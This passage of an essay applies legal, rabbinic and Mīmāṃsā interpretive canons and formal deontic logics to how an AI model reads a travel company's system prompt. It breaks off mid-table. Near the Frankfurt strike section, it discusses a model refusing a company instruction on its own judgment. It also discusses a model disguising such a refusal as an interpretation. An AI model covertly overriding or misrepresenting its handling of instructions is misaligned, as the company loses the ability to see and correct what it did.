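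The canon ejusdem generis ("of the same kind") limits general words at the end of a list to things like those listed. A federal law on arbitration exempts the employment contracts of "seamen, railroad employees, or any other class of workers" engaged in interstate commerce. Saint Clair Adams, who sold electronics in a California shop, argued that this included him. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the phrase covered only transport workers. If it covered everyone whose work involved interstate commerce, Congress would have had no reason to mention seamen and railroad employees.

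The canon applies only when the items in a list have something in common. Another law blocks certain claims over property detained by "any officer of customs or excise or any other law enforcement officer". A prisoner sued after some of his belongings went missing during a transfer, arguing that the law protected only officers doing customs work. The Court disagreed in 2008, again by five to four, reasoning that a single specific category followed by a general one did not form a list from which a reader could infer a narrower class.

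Naming one thing may also exclude others (expressio unius). Chief Justice Roberts explained in 2017 that if a zoo advertises four animals at its gate and then adds a sign that the giraffe is sick, visitors will assume the other three are well. The inference depends on whether the author would have mentioned the missing item if it belonged. If the travel company's prompt allows vouchers "for delays and cancellations", the model has some reason not to offer one for lost luggage. A list that ends in "and other providers" supports no such inference, because the company has said the list is incomplete.

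### Where the general word stands

Rabbi Ishmael held that the scope of a general term depends on whether it comes before or after the particular terms. Leviticus calls for an offering from the animals, "from the cattle and from the flock". The general term comes first, so it covers only the particular animals named after it, and a deer would not be an acceptable offering. In Exodus, a law about safekeeping mentions "a donkey, an ox, a sheep, or any animal". Here the general term comes last, so it extends the law to every animal.

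If general terms come both before and after a list of particulars, they cover whatever resembles the particulars. Deuteronomy lets a farmer who has brought his tithe money to Jerusalem spend it on whatever he desires, on cattle, sheep, wine or strong drink, and on whatever he asks for. The rabbis asked what those four purchases have in common. Some said all are products of other products and draw their growth from the ground. Others said all descend from things created from the earth. Abaye, a fourth-century rabbi, observed that the two answers differ over fish. He counted fish as growing from the ground, so the first answer includes them, but they were created from water, so the second excludes them.

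This rule is close to ejusdem generis. Both extend a list to things of the same kind, and under both the reader must decide which likeness matters, so the rabbis could disagree about fish much as Ginsburg and Kagan did. But an American judge starts with a broad phrase and uses the list to narrow it, while Ishmael starts with the particulars, since a general term before them adds nothing, and uses the closing general term to widen the list.

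The two also apply to different sentences. Ejusdem generis applies to a list that ends in a general term, and in such a list Ishmael let the general term cover everything. An American judge reading the law about the donkey, the ox and the sheep might well ask whether "any animal" meant only livestock.

Rabbi Akiva, unlike Ishmael, treated general terms as expanding a text's scope and particular terms as narrowing it, which usually led him to include more. For example, the command in Exodus to make a lampstand specifies pure gold, then repeats that the lampstand shall be made. Ishmael's method would allow another metal if necessary, since metals resemble gold, while Akiva's would allow any material except the one least like gold, which the rabbis took to be clay. This difference affected how later rabbis discussed a wooden lampstand, overlaid with tin, that the Hasmoneans had used in the Temple.

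### The same word elsewhere

Ishmael's rule of learning from context, much like the American canon about neighbouring words, interprets a word by the text around it. The commandment against stealing in the Ten Commandments doesn't specify what must not be stolen. The commandments just before it forbid murder and adultery, for which the Torah prescribes death, so the rabbis concluded that this one forbids kidnapping, another capital crime. Leviticus uses the same verb among laws about honest dealing, and there the rabbis took it to mean stealing property.

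The shared-word analogy (gezerah shavah) connects distant passages that use the same words. Leviticus twice tells a priest to wring off a bird's head, but only one of the passages mentions the neck. The rabbis applied that detail to both. This is reasonable because the expression occurs nowhere else in the Torah, so no other passage suggests a different meaning. Hillel went further and used the method to carry over a permission as well as a meaning. He argued that people could prepare the Passover offering on the Sabbath because the Torah uses the words "at its appointed time" both for it and for the daily offering, which priests made on the Sabbath too.

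When two passages share only common words, a reader can support almost any conclusion by choosing which passages to pair. The rabbis therefore ruled that a person could draw such an analogy only if he had received it from his teachers. In the Jerusalem Talmud, Hillel's audience rejects his arguments until he says that he heard the ruling from his own teachers. Some rabbis also required the shared words to be superfluous where they stood. Ishmael required this in one of the two passages, Rabbi Eliezer in both, and Akiva in neither.

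A prompt lacks the main safeguard, a chain of teachers, so a model should not transfer rules between lines just because they share a word. It can safely use the more modest American presumption that a word keeps its meaning throughout a text. If the company also told the model, in another line, to list "each provider (airline, hotel or car-hire firm)" on the invoice, that would be good evidence of what it meant by "provider".

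### The bus from the airport

In "airlines, hotels and other providers", the particular terms come before the general one. Ishmael would therefore include every provider, so the ban would cover the airport bus, insurers and phone networks. Śabara's preference for the primary meaning leads to the same reading, since nothing makes the broad sense of "provider" impossible. An American judge would instead limit the phrase to providers like airlines and hotels.

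The presumption that every word adds something favours the judge. If "other providers" meant all providers, the company could have left out airlines and hotels. But the class must include more than airlines and hotels, or "other providers" would add nothing. This rules out both extremes but leaves the bus's case unsettled, because the common feature could be selling travel or selling something that the travel company resells. Two examples are too few to show which feature the company had in mind.

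The rest of the prompt helps more with the word "discuss". The company also tells the model to book the cheapest flight, which it can hardly do without telling the customer which airline she will fly with. So "discuss" must mean more than "mention". On this reading, the model may name the bus company even if the ban covers it, but should not compare its service with a rival's.

The judge's approach seems the best of the three for the list, because an English speaker who adds "and other" to a list usually has similar things in mind. This claim about how people read needs evidence from readers. Critics of the canons have also long complained that many of them have an opposing canon.

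### When people repeat themselves

The presumption against surplus words was useful for the company's list, but it can cause mistakes in a conversation. In its instructions for the preliminary offerings of the new- and full-moon sacrifices, the Veda repeats the verb "he sacrifices" in one short sentence after another. Mīmāṃsā authors concluded that each repetition commands a separate offering. If a customer writes, "Book the 9:40 to Lisbon. Please, just book the 9:40 to Lisbon," a model that interprets her repetition the same way might buy her two tickets.

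Muslim jurists discussed almost the same case of a repeated command. They generally preferred to read a repeated sentence as adding something new, not as emphasis, and some held that a repeated command must be carried out a second time. But they recognised that a man who says "give me water, give me water" is thirsty and wants one drink. The situation showed whether carrying out the command again made sense.

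Companies often stress a rule in a system prompt by stating it twice, as in "Never share a customer's booking with anyone else. Under no circumstances share a customer's booking." A reader who assumes the second sentence must add something may infer that "never" alone allows exceptions. That inference weakens the "never" in every rule stated only once.

Ishmael's view that the Torah speaks in human language suits prompts better, and his approach to longer repetitions is also sensible. Numbers repeats a law from Leviticus about paying for a wrong and adds that in certain cases the payment goes to the priests. Ishmael thought this addition explained why the law was repeated, so the reader did not need to find new meaning in the rest. Akiva thought that everything in a repeated passage called for interpretation. People who write prompts often copy a block of text and change one line. If the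 travel company pastes its flight rules into a section on hotels and changes only the cancellation period, a model that followed Ishmael would apply the new period and read the other rules as before.

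## When may a reader depart from the words to serve their purpose?

An order's words can cover less than its purpose requires. In Bhartṛhari's *Vākyapadīya*, a Sanskrit work on language from about the fifth century, someone tells a child to guard the butter from the crows, and even a child knows to keep a dog away too. In another version, from the *Laukikanyayakośa*, a collection of everyday Indian maxims, the guard drives the crows away from some curds but lets a dog eat the curds. The maxim describes a thoughtless person who has not understood that "crows" stands for every animal that spoils curds.

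The child can be confident because the order has only one plausible purpose, to protect the butter. But if the family had put the bowl out for its dog, the same guess would leave the dog hungry. Śabara also let people go beyond the words in ordinary life, but not at a sacrifice, so his priest left the goblets unwiped.

### Soup meat

Francis Lieber, a German-born American jurist, gives a household example in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839). A housekeeper hands a servant some money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber lists eight things the servant has to understand without being told. He should go at once, or when his other work is done. The money is for the meat, not a present. He should buy the cuts the house normally uses for soup, get the best he can at a fair price, go to the usual butcher or a convenient stall, and bring back the change. He should add nothing harmful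 to the meat, and the meat is for the family, not for him.

Lieber thought that spelling out all eight would not have helped the housekeeper, because each specification would need further ones. He mentioned nursery tales about a pedant who explains his explanations until he dies of hunger. The editor of the 1880 edition added a real case. After a boiler explosion on a Thames steamer killed a fireman in 1838, the coroner's jury described the event in such detail that it recorded ten gallons of scalding water and half a bushel of cinders. A court still found the description fatally defective, because the jury hadn't dated the explosion and because "instantly died" might mean that he died the next day.

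The guard who chases the dog widens his order to fit its purpose. The servant narrows his order when he passes over a shop across town that also sells soup meat. Both are trying to do what the person who gave the order wanted. A servant who buys turnips instead because he thinks the family eats too much meat has refused the order, even if he says he was serving the family's health.

It helps to imagine telling the author about the case. The owner of the butter would say that of course she meant dogs too, and the housekeeper would agree about the distant shop. If either disagreed, a reader who only wanted to serve her purpose would change the decision. The servant with the turnips would not change his, because it never depended on what the housekeeper meant.

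### The rector of Holy Trinity

Under the absurdity doctrine, courts presume that legislators intended an exception wherever the literal words of a statute would lead to an absurd result. A law of Bologna punished anyone who "drew blood in the streets", but it did not apply to a surgeon who opened the vein of a man who had collapsed in a fit. An English statute made it a felony to break out of prison, but judges excused a prisoner who fled a fire. In the nineteenth century, the US Supreme Court excused a sheriff who had delayed the mail by arresting its carrier for murder.

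The Court's best-known use of the idea, in 1892, was much less obvious. An 1885 law made it illegal to help a foreigner migrate to the United States under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". Holy Trinity, a church in New York, had hired an English clergyman, E. Walpole Warren, as its rector, and the government sought the penalty. In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States*, Justice Brewer conceded that the contract was within the letter of the law, but held that the law did not cover it because it was outside the law's spirit and its makers' intention.

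Brewer had evidence for this. The law's title mentioned only "labor", which people do not usually take to include preaching. Congress had acted because employers were bringing in large numbers of unskilled workers at low wages, and nobody had complained of a surplus of clergymen. A Senate committee had written that it would have preferred "manual labor", but it left the wording alone because it wanted the bill passed that session and expected courts to read it as covering only manual work.

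Each point has an answer. The law listed exceptions for actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, and Congress would have had no reason to exempt lecturers from a law that covered only manual work. Brewer admitted that this argument had "great force". The committee had considered the narrower words but put the broader ones to a vote. A textualist would say that the broader words are the law, whatever the committee hoped they would mean.

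The case also illustrates the textualists' suspicion that a judge will read his own purpose into a law, because this law had at least two purposes and the result depends on which the judge puts first. Brewer quoted a lower-court judge who said that the law was meant to protect American wages and also to discourage immigrants who could not pay their own passage. A penniless clergyman whose church bought his ticket does not threaten labourers' wages, so excluding him would serve only the second aim.

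Brewer then argued that no law could have a purpose hostile to religion, because Americans were "a religious people", citing Columbus's commission and several colonial charters. This argument does not depend on anything in the 1885 law. A judge who relied on it alone would be protecting religion from Congress, which is closer to refusing a command than to narrowing it.

### The babysitter's road trip

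Textualists also let the surgeon go free, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave a textualist explanation in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). In a criminal code, she wrote, a reasonable reader expects "drew blood" to describe violence. On this view, the surgeon never did what the law forbade, so the judge doesn't have to add an exception. Śabara reasoned similarly about the initiate and the daily alms.

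The case concerned a plan by the Secretary of Education to cancel student loans under a law that let him "waive or modify" certain rules. The Court rejected the plan, relying partly on the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency takes a step of great economic and political importance. Critics regard the doctrine as a departure from the text. Barrett agreed that some canons, such as constitutional avoidance, do depart from the text, but she thought this doctrine only describes how people understand a general permission.

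Barrett gave two examples. A grocer who usually keeps 200 apples tells a clerk to buy apples for the store, and the clerk should realise that he may not buy 1,000. A parent leaving for the weekend hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. She thought it "highly doubtful" that the trip fits a reasonable understanding of the instruction. She allowed that context could change the answer, for instance if the parent had left park tickets on the counter or mentioned a budget of $2,000, or if the babysitter were the children's grandmother.

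In *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024) tested whether ordinary people share her view. They analysed answers from 475 Americans recruited online. Each participant read that a parent had told a babysitter, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend", and then read one of five versions of what the babysitter did. Participants decided whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the response was from 1 to 7. The researchers later repeated the study with 445 people.

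| What the babysitter did | Called it a violation | Same, in the repeat study | Average reasonableness, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film for everyone | 0% | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played card games and bought nothing | 49% | 30% | 5.83 |
| Took the children to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 4.68 |
| Rented a film that only the babysitter watched | 89% | 81% | 3.32 |
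| Hired an entertainer with a live alligator | 10% | 21% | 3.12 |

Participants found the alligator about as unreasonable as the babysitter's private film, but few called the alligator a violation. They seem to have tolerated an excessive way of entertaining the children far more readily than spending the money on something else. Judgments about violation also correlated more strongly with the instruction's literal meaning (0.67) than with its purpose (0.49).

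Some defenders of Barrett's argument objected that the researchers had asked the wrong people. Josh Blackman, a law professor writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, thought that parents usually leave specific instructions and that a road trip would need express permission. But in the repeat study, only 7% of parents called the park trip a violation. The wording of the question mattered more. When the researchers asked whether an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow the trip, only 57% said yes. Squitieri argues in *Placing Legal Context in Context* that ordinary meaning is a legal concept and that surveys like this one miss the legal context in which Congress delegates power.

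The researchers' story was also more favorable to the babysitter than Barrett's. It left out that the park was out of town, and every version ended with the children having fun. The parent in the researchers' story explicitly ordered the babysitter to use the card, which Barrett's parent did not do, and this may be why so many people faulted the card games.

The results are still evidence against Barrett's claim that people understand the words themselves to imply a limit, but they are weaker evidence against her advice to the clerk, who she says "will not have a job for long" if he stretches his instructions. Participants rated the park trip only a little above the middle of the scale, and a parent could easily accept that the babysitter had obeyed and still never hire her again. Likewise, an AI model may avoid violating its instructions and still fall well short of what the company wanted.

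In another study, Tobia and colleagues tested whether words seem less clear when more depends on them. They had 469 people read about Bob, who wants to deposit money at his bank on a Saturday. When a lot depended on the deposit, 86% said that Bob knew the bank would be open, compared with 95% when little did. But the stakes made no difference to how clear people found the bank's notice about its hours. A company that wants its model to check before a high-stakes step should therefore tell it to check, rather than expect it to read a broad permission more narrowly as the stakes rise.

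### A widow's pledge

The rabbis argued about whether a reader may narrow a law by working out the reason for it. Deuteronomy forbids a creditor to take a widow's garment as a pledge for a loan. In the *Babylonian Talmud*, Rabbi Judah applies this to every widow, but Rabbi Simeon applies it only to poor ones. A creditor has to return a pledge when a poor person needs it, so his repeated visits to a poor widow would make her neighbours gossip. A rich widow can do without the garment, so Rabbi Simeon thought the ban did not cover her.

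The two rabbis seem to swap positions on another law. Deuteronomy says that a king must not take many wives, "that his heart turn not away". Judah let the king have many wives as long as they did not lead him astray. Simeon forbade him even one wife who would lead him astray, and forbade many even if they were all as righteous as Abigail, one of King David's wives.

The Talmud explains that Judah did not normally look for the reason behind a law, but he used the reason here because the verse states it. Simeon would have worked out the reason for himself, so the verse did not need to state it. He therefore took the stated reason as a second ban, on any wife who would turn the king's heart.

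Judah's view of the widow's pledge prevailed. Ohr Somayach's *Bava Metzia 114*, a digest of the Talmud from a Jerusalem yeshiva, notes that the majority rejected Simeon's practice of limiting a law by its presumed reason. Maimonides' *Sefer HaMitzvot, Negative Commandments* also applies the ban to poor and rich widows alike. This makes sense if the reader may have guessed the law's reason wrong. If the law protects widows because they are grieving, or because they have nobody to argue with a creditor for them, a rich widow may need it as much as a poor one.

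The rabbis were more willing to rely on a reason when the text gave it. Deuteronomy forbids taking a millstone as a pledge because that would be taking "a man's life", and the rabbis extended the ban to everything people use to prepare food. But even a stated reason can mislead an overconfident reader. According to another passage in the Talmud, King Solomon thought he could take many wives without going astray, but the Bible reports that they turned his heart.

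### Base within the letter of the law

A reader who keeps strictly to the words can also defeat their purpose. Nahmanides (Ramban) describes such a person in *Ramban on Leviticus*. The Torah forbids certain foods and sexual relations but permits meat, wine and sex within marriage, so a man could be a glutton, a drunk and a foul talker without breaking any specific prohibition. Nahmanides calls him a "sordid person within the permissible realm of the Torah".

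Nahmanides found the remedy in the Torah's command "Ye shall be holy". Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, had taken this to mean keeping away from forbidden sexual relations and other sins. Nahmanides took it as a general command to be moderate in what the law permits. He thought the Torah often adds a general command after a list of specific ones. For example, it forbids theft, robbery and cheating, then commands people to do "that which is right and good". Similarly, its command to rest on the Sabbath follows bans on particular kinds of work, and rules out strenuous tasks that are not on the list. He explains in a comment on Deuteronomy, which appears in Sefaria's *Right and Good*, that the Torah does this because it could not mention every aspect of how people deal with their neighbours.

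TorahWeb's *Ramban, Kedoshim*, a lecture on the passage, points out that the glutton therefore does break the law, because he breaks the command to be holy. Nahmanides goes beyond the specific rules, as Brewer did, but he has a verse that authorizes it. A company can give its model the same authority by ending its prompt with a line such as "In anything we haven't covered, act as a considerate travel agent would." Such a general command is vague, however. Nahmanides could recommend less wine, but "be holy" does not specify how much less.

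### The strike in Frankfurt

The travel company's instruction about airlines, hotels and other providers covers the customer's question about the Frankfurt strike, but the instruction has two plausible purposes. If the company wanted to stop the model from promoting or criticising other firms, an answer would do no harm. If it wanted to avoid giving advice about delays, an answer would defeat that purpose.

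Simeon would choose the more likely purpose and narrow the line to fit it. If he chose wrongly, the customer might miss her connection because she trusted a guess about the strike, and the company would have lost a protection it thought it had. The company might not find out for months, since the model would have reported nothing unusual. Judah would apply the line as written because the company gave no reason for it, but he would narrow it if the company had added "so that we don't seem to recommend one firm over another". Brewer would look for evidence of what prompted the line, but the model has no committee report to consult.

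Reading the line more broadly is risky for the same reason. Suppose the customer asks about a strike on the railway to the airport, and the company does not sell train tickets. If the line was written with delays in mind, "airlines" may stand for a larger group that includes trains, as the crows did for other animals. If it was written with rival firms in mind, a model that refuses to discuss the trains withholds useful information for no reason. The customer might then miss her flight, whereas the owner of the butter would probably forgive a guard who chased off one animal too many.

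The model can often avoid choosing by looking for a reply that suits every likely purpose. It could write, "I can't advise on the strike. The airline's website will show whether your connection is running, and if it's cancelled I can help you change your booking." This reply doesn't promote a rival or predict a delay, and it tells the customer where to look. It departs slightly from the words, since a strict reader might say that mentioning the airline's website is discussing an airline, but the company is unlikely to object under either purpose.

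Refusing an instruction is different from interpreting it. Suppose the company explains that it wants customers to hear nothing about strikes until the deadline for free cancellation has passed. The instruction's purpose now clearly covers the customer's question. A model that tells her about the strike anyway is refusing the instruction, and may have good reason to, since the company is using the model against her. But it should not claim that "discuss airlines" never covered strikes. An open refusal lets the company see what happened and object if the model has misjudged it. If the model presents its refusal as an interpretation, the company may spend weeks rewriting a line that the model had already understood.

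## Can the old rules be written in a form a machine can apply?

Some of the old rules can. Since about 2015, a group of logicians and Sanskrit scholars, based mainly in Vienna, has been turning Mīmāṃsā maxims into formulas that a computer can check. They began with a dispute about a rite for killing someone. Their main aim was to understand the Sanskrit texts, though Freschi and colleagues also mention "ethical machines" as a field that needs such methods.

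### A rite for killing an enemy

Mīmāṃsā authors took the Veda to forbid harming any living being. Yet under one Vedic command, a person who wants to kill an enemy must perform the śyena, a one-day offering of the drink soma meant to cause the enemy's death. The Veda therefore seems to require a harm it forbids.

Applied mechanically, the specificity rule would permit the rite, because the command to perform it covers only people who want to kill an enemy, while the ban covers everyone. But Prabhākara, Kumārila and Maṇḍana all held that nobody should perform it. Their reasons, as van Berkel and colleagues reconstruct them, were quite different.

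Prabhākara held that the command binds anyone who has the desire it mentions. He treated a desire to kill as a decision already made, so anyone the command binds has already done wrong. Logicians call this kind of duty a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after someone has violated another duty. Prabhākara's follower Śālikanātha added that the desire itself is forbidden, so nobody should ever come under the command.

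Kumārila classed the śyena, a rite for killing an enemy, as an elective sacrifice, which a person may skip and lose only its result. The ban on harm is not optional, so the person should skip the rite. Maṇḍana accepted that the śyena is a means to an enemy's death but held that it is also a means to bad karma, which he thought no rational person would accept for any worldly benefit.

Other Indian thinkers disagreed with all three. The Sāṅkhya school held that prohibitions outrank prescriptions. Veṅkaṭanātha, who lived around 1300, read the Veda as God's will, so he had to find a use for every part of it. He thought a person who had to kill, perhaps to stop a murderer, should use the śyena because it would make the enemy suffer less.

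### Obligation with a condition

Deontic logic deals with obligation and prohibition. Its standard version, which goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951, adds the phrase "it is obligatory that" to ordinary logic. The two Vedic commands contradict each other when written in this form, because harm becomes both obligatory and forbidden.

*Mīmāṃsā deontic logic* (Ciabattoni, Freschi and colleagues, 2015) avoids this by attaching a condition to every obligation. O(φ/ψ) means "φ is obligatory, given ψ", where Greek letters stand for any statements. The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then" and □ for "necessarily". ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true, so O(φ/⊤) is a duty without conditions. The paper's basic Mīmāṃsā deontic logic adds three axioms to this language, each drawn from maxims in the Sanskrit texts.

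| Maxim in plain words | Axiom |
|---|---|
| If a duty requires some further act, that act is a duty too | (□(φ → ψ) ∧ O(φ/θ)) → O(ψ/θ) |
| Two acts that exclude each other cannot both be duties under the same condition | □(ψ → ¬φ) → ¬(O(φ/θ) ∧ O(ψ/θ)) |
| Equivalent conditions bring the same duties | (□((ψ → θ) ∧ (θ → ψ)) ∧ O(φ/ψ)) → O(φ/θ) |

Śabara used the maxim about further acts to argue that a student must learn the Veda before enquiring into duty, since the enquiry consists of discussing Vedic texts. Under the same maxim, if the travel company's model must book a flight and cannot book one without a date, it must find out the date. The maxim about acts that exclude each other is called the half-hen, because nobody can cook half a hen and keep the other half for its eggs.

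Under the axiom about equivalent conditions, a duty of all bachelors is also a duty of all unmarried men. It does not become a duty of blond unmarried men, because the logic never carries a duty over to a narrower condition. The śyena therefore causes no contradiction. The duty to avoid harm has the condition ⊤ and the duty to sacrifice has the condition of wanting to kill, so the half-hen axiom, which requires both duties to have the same condition, does not apply.

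Ciabattoni and her co-authors also gave a procedure for checking whether a formula follows from the axioms. It always finishes, so in this sense a machine can apply the rules, although the time needed may grow exponentially with the length of the formula. But the logic is consistent partly because few conclusions follow from it. When a general ban implies nothing about a particular case, it gives no guidance there, so it cannot conflict with other rules.

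### Three logics for one rite

Van Berkel and colleagues built a separate logic for each of the three authors and added a separate symbol for prohibition, F(φ/ψ), which means "φ is forbidden, given ψ". They did this because Mīmāṃsā authors did not treat a prohibition as an obligation to refrain. A ban also covers whatever involves the forbidden act, so someone who may not cross the ocean may not take a job on the other side. The researchers also added a rule that two compatible fixed duties combine into one, as with brushing and flossing one's teeth.

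In Prabhākara's logic, the dispute comes down to four formulas:

- F(harm/⊤): harm is always forbidden.
- O(śyena/desire): the śyena is obligatory for someone who wants to kill an enemy.
- □(śyena → death): performing it always causes a death.
- □(death → harm): causing a death is always harm.

To show that these are consistent, the researchers described eight situations. A person may do no harm, harm without killing, kill by other means, or kill with the śyena, and in each case may or may not want to kill. Only a person who neither wants to kill nor does harm breaks no command. Someone who wants to kill breaks one whatever he does, since he either neglects the śyena or causes harm. This fits Prabhākara's view that the wrong lies in the desire.

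Kumārila's logic adds a symbol, E(φ/ψ), for an elective act. The formula for the rite becomes E(śyena/desire), and elective acts have no logical connection with obligations or prohibitions. A person who wants to kill and does nothing about it is now blameless, so two of the eight situations are free of violations.

Maṇḍana's logic defines duty in terms of actions and their results, instead of giving it a basic symbol. I(Δ/φ/χ) stands for "action Δ is a means to result φ in circumstances χ". This holds if four things are true: doing Δ in those circumstances guarantees φ, the circumstances can occur, the person can do Δ in them, and the person can refrain. An action is obligatory if it is a means to R, a reduction in bad karma, and not to P, an increase in bad karma. It is forbidden if it is a means to P and not to R. An elective action is a means to some other result, such as rain.

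The śyena rite guarantees a death, a death is a harm, and harm guarantees bad karma. A person can choose whether to perform the rite. It is therefore forbidden, provided it does not also reduce bad karma. It is still a means to the enemy's death, and the two statements are consistent in Maṇḍana's logic. The logic does not include the step in which a rational person weighs the enemy's death against the bad karma and gives up the killing.

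The researchers report that all three formal solutions match the explanations in the Sanskrit texts. The match is some evidence that they translated the texts well, but it is a weak test of the logics themselves because they drew the axioms from the same Sanskrit authors.

A machine that had to act would also need a step that Prabhākara's and Kumārila's logics omit by design. Given O(French/refund) and the fact that a customer has asked about a refund, these logics do not allow the inference that the model now ought to reply in French, though most people would make it. They only express what is obligatory given a refund question, so another part of the program would have to notice the question and act on it.

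### Six modern puzzles

A better test comes from puzzles that twentieth-century logicians invented to expose faults in deontic logics. The Mīmāṃsā authors never saw them.

| Puzzle | Prabhākara and Kumārila | Maṇḍana |
|---|---|---|
| **Chisholm:** You ought to help your neighbours. If you go, tell them you are coming; if you don't, don't tell them. You don't go. These should be consistent. | Solved | Solved in 4 of 8 translations |
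| **Gentle murder:** Don't kill, but if you do, kill gently. You kill. No duty to kill should follow. | Solved | Solved in 3 of 4 translations |
| **Considerate assassin:** Don't kill. Don't offer cigarettes. If you kill the witness, offer him a cigarette. Only the two cigarette rules should conflict. | Not solved: no conflict appears | Solved in 5 of 6 translations |
| **Ross:** "Mail the letter" should not imply "mail it or burn it". | Not solved | Solved |
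| **Good Samaritan:** A duty to help someone who has been robbed should not imply that someone ought to be robbed. | Solved | Solved |
| **Alternative service:** "Fight or do alternative service" and "don't fight" should imply a duty to do alternative service. | Solved if both are obligations | Solved if both are prohibitions |

Ross's puzzle arises in the logics of Prabhākara and Kumārila because of the maxim about further acts. Anyone who mails a letter has necessarily mailed it or burned it, so the duty to mail it implies a duty to mail it or burn it. Maṇḍana's logic avoids the puzzle because mailing a letter may bring about a good result that burning it does not. But his logic also gives up the maxim, so it contains no duty to find out a customer's travel date, since knowing the date doesn't get her a ticket. Maṇḍana answered that a sensible person will take the necessary steps anyway.

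The paper is too generous about the assassin puzzle when it claims that Maṇḍana's logic solves all six puzzles if the translation follows the spirit of the Mīmāṃsā authors. A Mīmāṃsā author would probably read both "don't kill" and "don't offer cigarettes" as prohibitions. If both are prohibitions and the rule about the witness is an obligation, the logic produces an unwanted conflict between that rule and the ban on killing. If all three are prohibitions, the logic fails to produce the conflict over cigarettes that it should. The logic solves the puzzle only if the translator treats at least one of the bans as an obligation to refrain.

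### Letting the narrower command win

The basic logic cannot apply the specificity rule, because it never extends a general command to a special case where a narrower one could override it. Lellmann, Gulisano and Ciabattoni (2021), in *Mīmāṃsā deontic reasoning using specificity*, addressed this with a system that starts with a list of explicit commands and extends each one to narrower conditions unless a more specific command blocks it. They proved that a program can always determine whether a given command follows.

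Gulisano (2021), in *Normative reasoning in Mīmāṃsā*, applies such a system to the ban on harm and the command to sacrifice an animal. In plain steps, the reasoning is:

1. The list contains F(harm/⊤) and O(kill/rite).
2. Killing an animal is always harm, and "during the rite" is a narrower condition than "always".
3. If the ban extended to the rite, harm would be forbidden there, and so would killing the animal.
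4. But killing the animal is obligatory there, and no act can be both obligatory and forbidden under the same condition.
5. The command to kill is the more specific of the two, so the system does not extend the ban to the rite.
6. It concludes that killing the animal during the rite is obligatory and not forbidden.

The ban stays on the list and still applies elsewhere. The travel company's lines work the same way. With O(English/⊤) and O(French/refund) on the list, the system extends the English line to a question about luggage but not to one about a refund. The basic logic could not extend the English line even to the luggage question.

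If two commands conflict and neither is more specific, the system requires the person to obey at least one of them, which corresponds to the Mīmāṃsā option. Gulisano also describes a ranking of sources. The Veda comes first, followed by "recollected" texts based on it, then the conduct of people who have studied it, and finally their inner sense of approval. Each source draws its authority from the one above it.

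Defeasible deontic logic, another modern system, developed over roughly the past two decades, handles exceptions by letting someone specify which rule wins in each pair. This is more flexible, since the narrower rule need not always win. But a company with a thousand-line prompt would have a great many pairs to consider, while the Mīmāṃsā approach needs only one general principle.

Some exceptions lift a ban without imposing the opposite duty. Gulisano imagines a rule against eating during a sacrifice. If a second rule requires people to eat when the sacrifice lasts more than three days, it replaces the ban with a duty to eat. But a rule that eating is not forbidden to the sick leaves them free to eat or fast. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi (2025) have since written a separate logic for Mīmāṃsā permissions and applied it to a case from Sanskrit jurisprudence.

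### Noodles and fence panels

All these logics are about which commands hold. Someone who has several things to do also needs to know their order, and Mīmāṃsā authors recognised six grounds for deciding it:

- a direct statement, such as "do this, then that"
- the purpose of each step
- the order in which the text gives the steps
- the position of a step in the ritual
- the order of the main acts that the minor steps serve
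- the procedure already under way in a repeated task

In a standard example of purpose, a text mentions an offering first and the cooking of gruel second. The gruel is for the offering, so the priest cooks it first.

*A Mīmāmsā Inspired Framework for Instruction Sequencing in AI Agents* (Srinivasan, 2025) formalizes direct statement, purpose and repeated procedure. Each instruction becomes a pair of an action and its objects, such as (chop, {tomato}). Its value is S (satisfied) if the agent carries it out and V (violated) if the agent doesn't. If the instruction has a stated goal and the agent has no intention of reaching it, the value is N. For example, "Book a flight to get to the wedding" has the value N for a customer who doesn't intend to go. Kumārila's elective sacrifices are similar.

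In Srinivasan's first example, a robot making a tomato noodle stir-fry gets instructions to pick noodles, cook noodles, chop tomato, and fry and combine. One instruction can properly follow another if they share an object and the first leaves that object in the state the second needs. Cooking the noodles leaves them soft, and frying needs soft noodles, so cooking comes first. Chopping comes before frying for the same reason.

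The recipe as written still fails one of Srinivasan's tests. A corollary in the paper makes a sequence invalid if two neighbouring steps share no object, and "cook noodles" and "chop tomato" share none. A cook would see that they can chop the tomato any time before the frying. To represent this, someone has to write the recipe as two parallel chains, one for the noodles and one for the tomato, that join at the frying step.

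In the second example, the robot must paint a fence with ten panels, each of which needs primer and two coats. It can finish each panel before starting the next, or apply each layer to all ten panels before starting the next layer. Mīmāṃsā authors had maxims for both methods. A priest who must sprinkle, thresh and recite a mantra over rice, barley and millet may perform all three actions on one grain before moving to the next, or perform each action on all three grains before starting the next action.

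Both methods put the thirty steps in an acceptable order, and the formulas do not rank one above the other. A painter would probably go stage by stage, so that the first panel can dry while she primes the others. The framework could account for this if someone specified that the first coat needs dry primer. Finishing one panel at a time would then require a pause. But Srinivasan writes "wait" as an action with no objects, so by the same corollary it could not come between two coats of paint.

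Srinivasan proves that the framework's two deduction rules yield all the valid sequences and no invalid ones. This is a modest result, because the rules and the definition of a valid sequence impose nearly the same requirements. The proof doesn't show that a valid sequence is the one the instruction's author wanted. The paper reports no experiment on a language model. It mentions an agent called MIRA that uses language models to write instructions and check their order, but leaves the details to a later paper.

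### A table of noughts and ones

Rabbi Michael Abraham, whose work on the middot came up earlier, has worked with the logicians Dov Gabbay and Uri Schild on formal models of Talmudic reasoning. Their model of kal va-chomer, the argument from a lesser case to a greater one, starts with a table that has one blank square. In the other squares, 1 means a rule applies and 0 means it does not. The reader tries both numbers in the blank and keeps the one that leaves the simpler pattern.

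The dispute about the goring ox shows how this works. Here 1 means that the owner owes something.

| Damage | In a public place | On the victim's land |
|---|---|---|
| Eating or trampling | 0 | 1 |
| Goring | 1 | ? |

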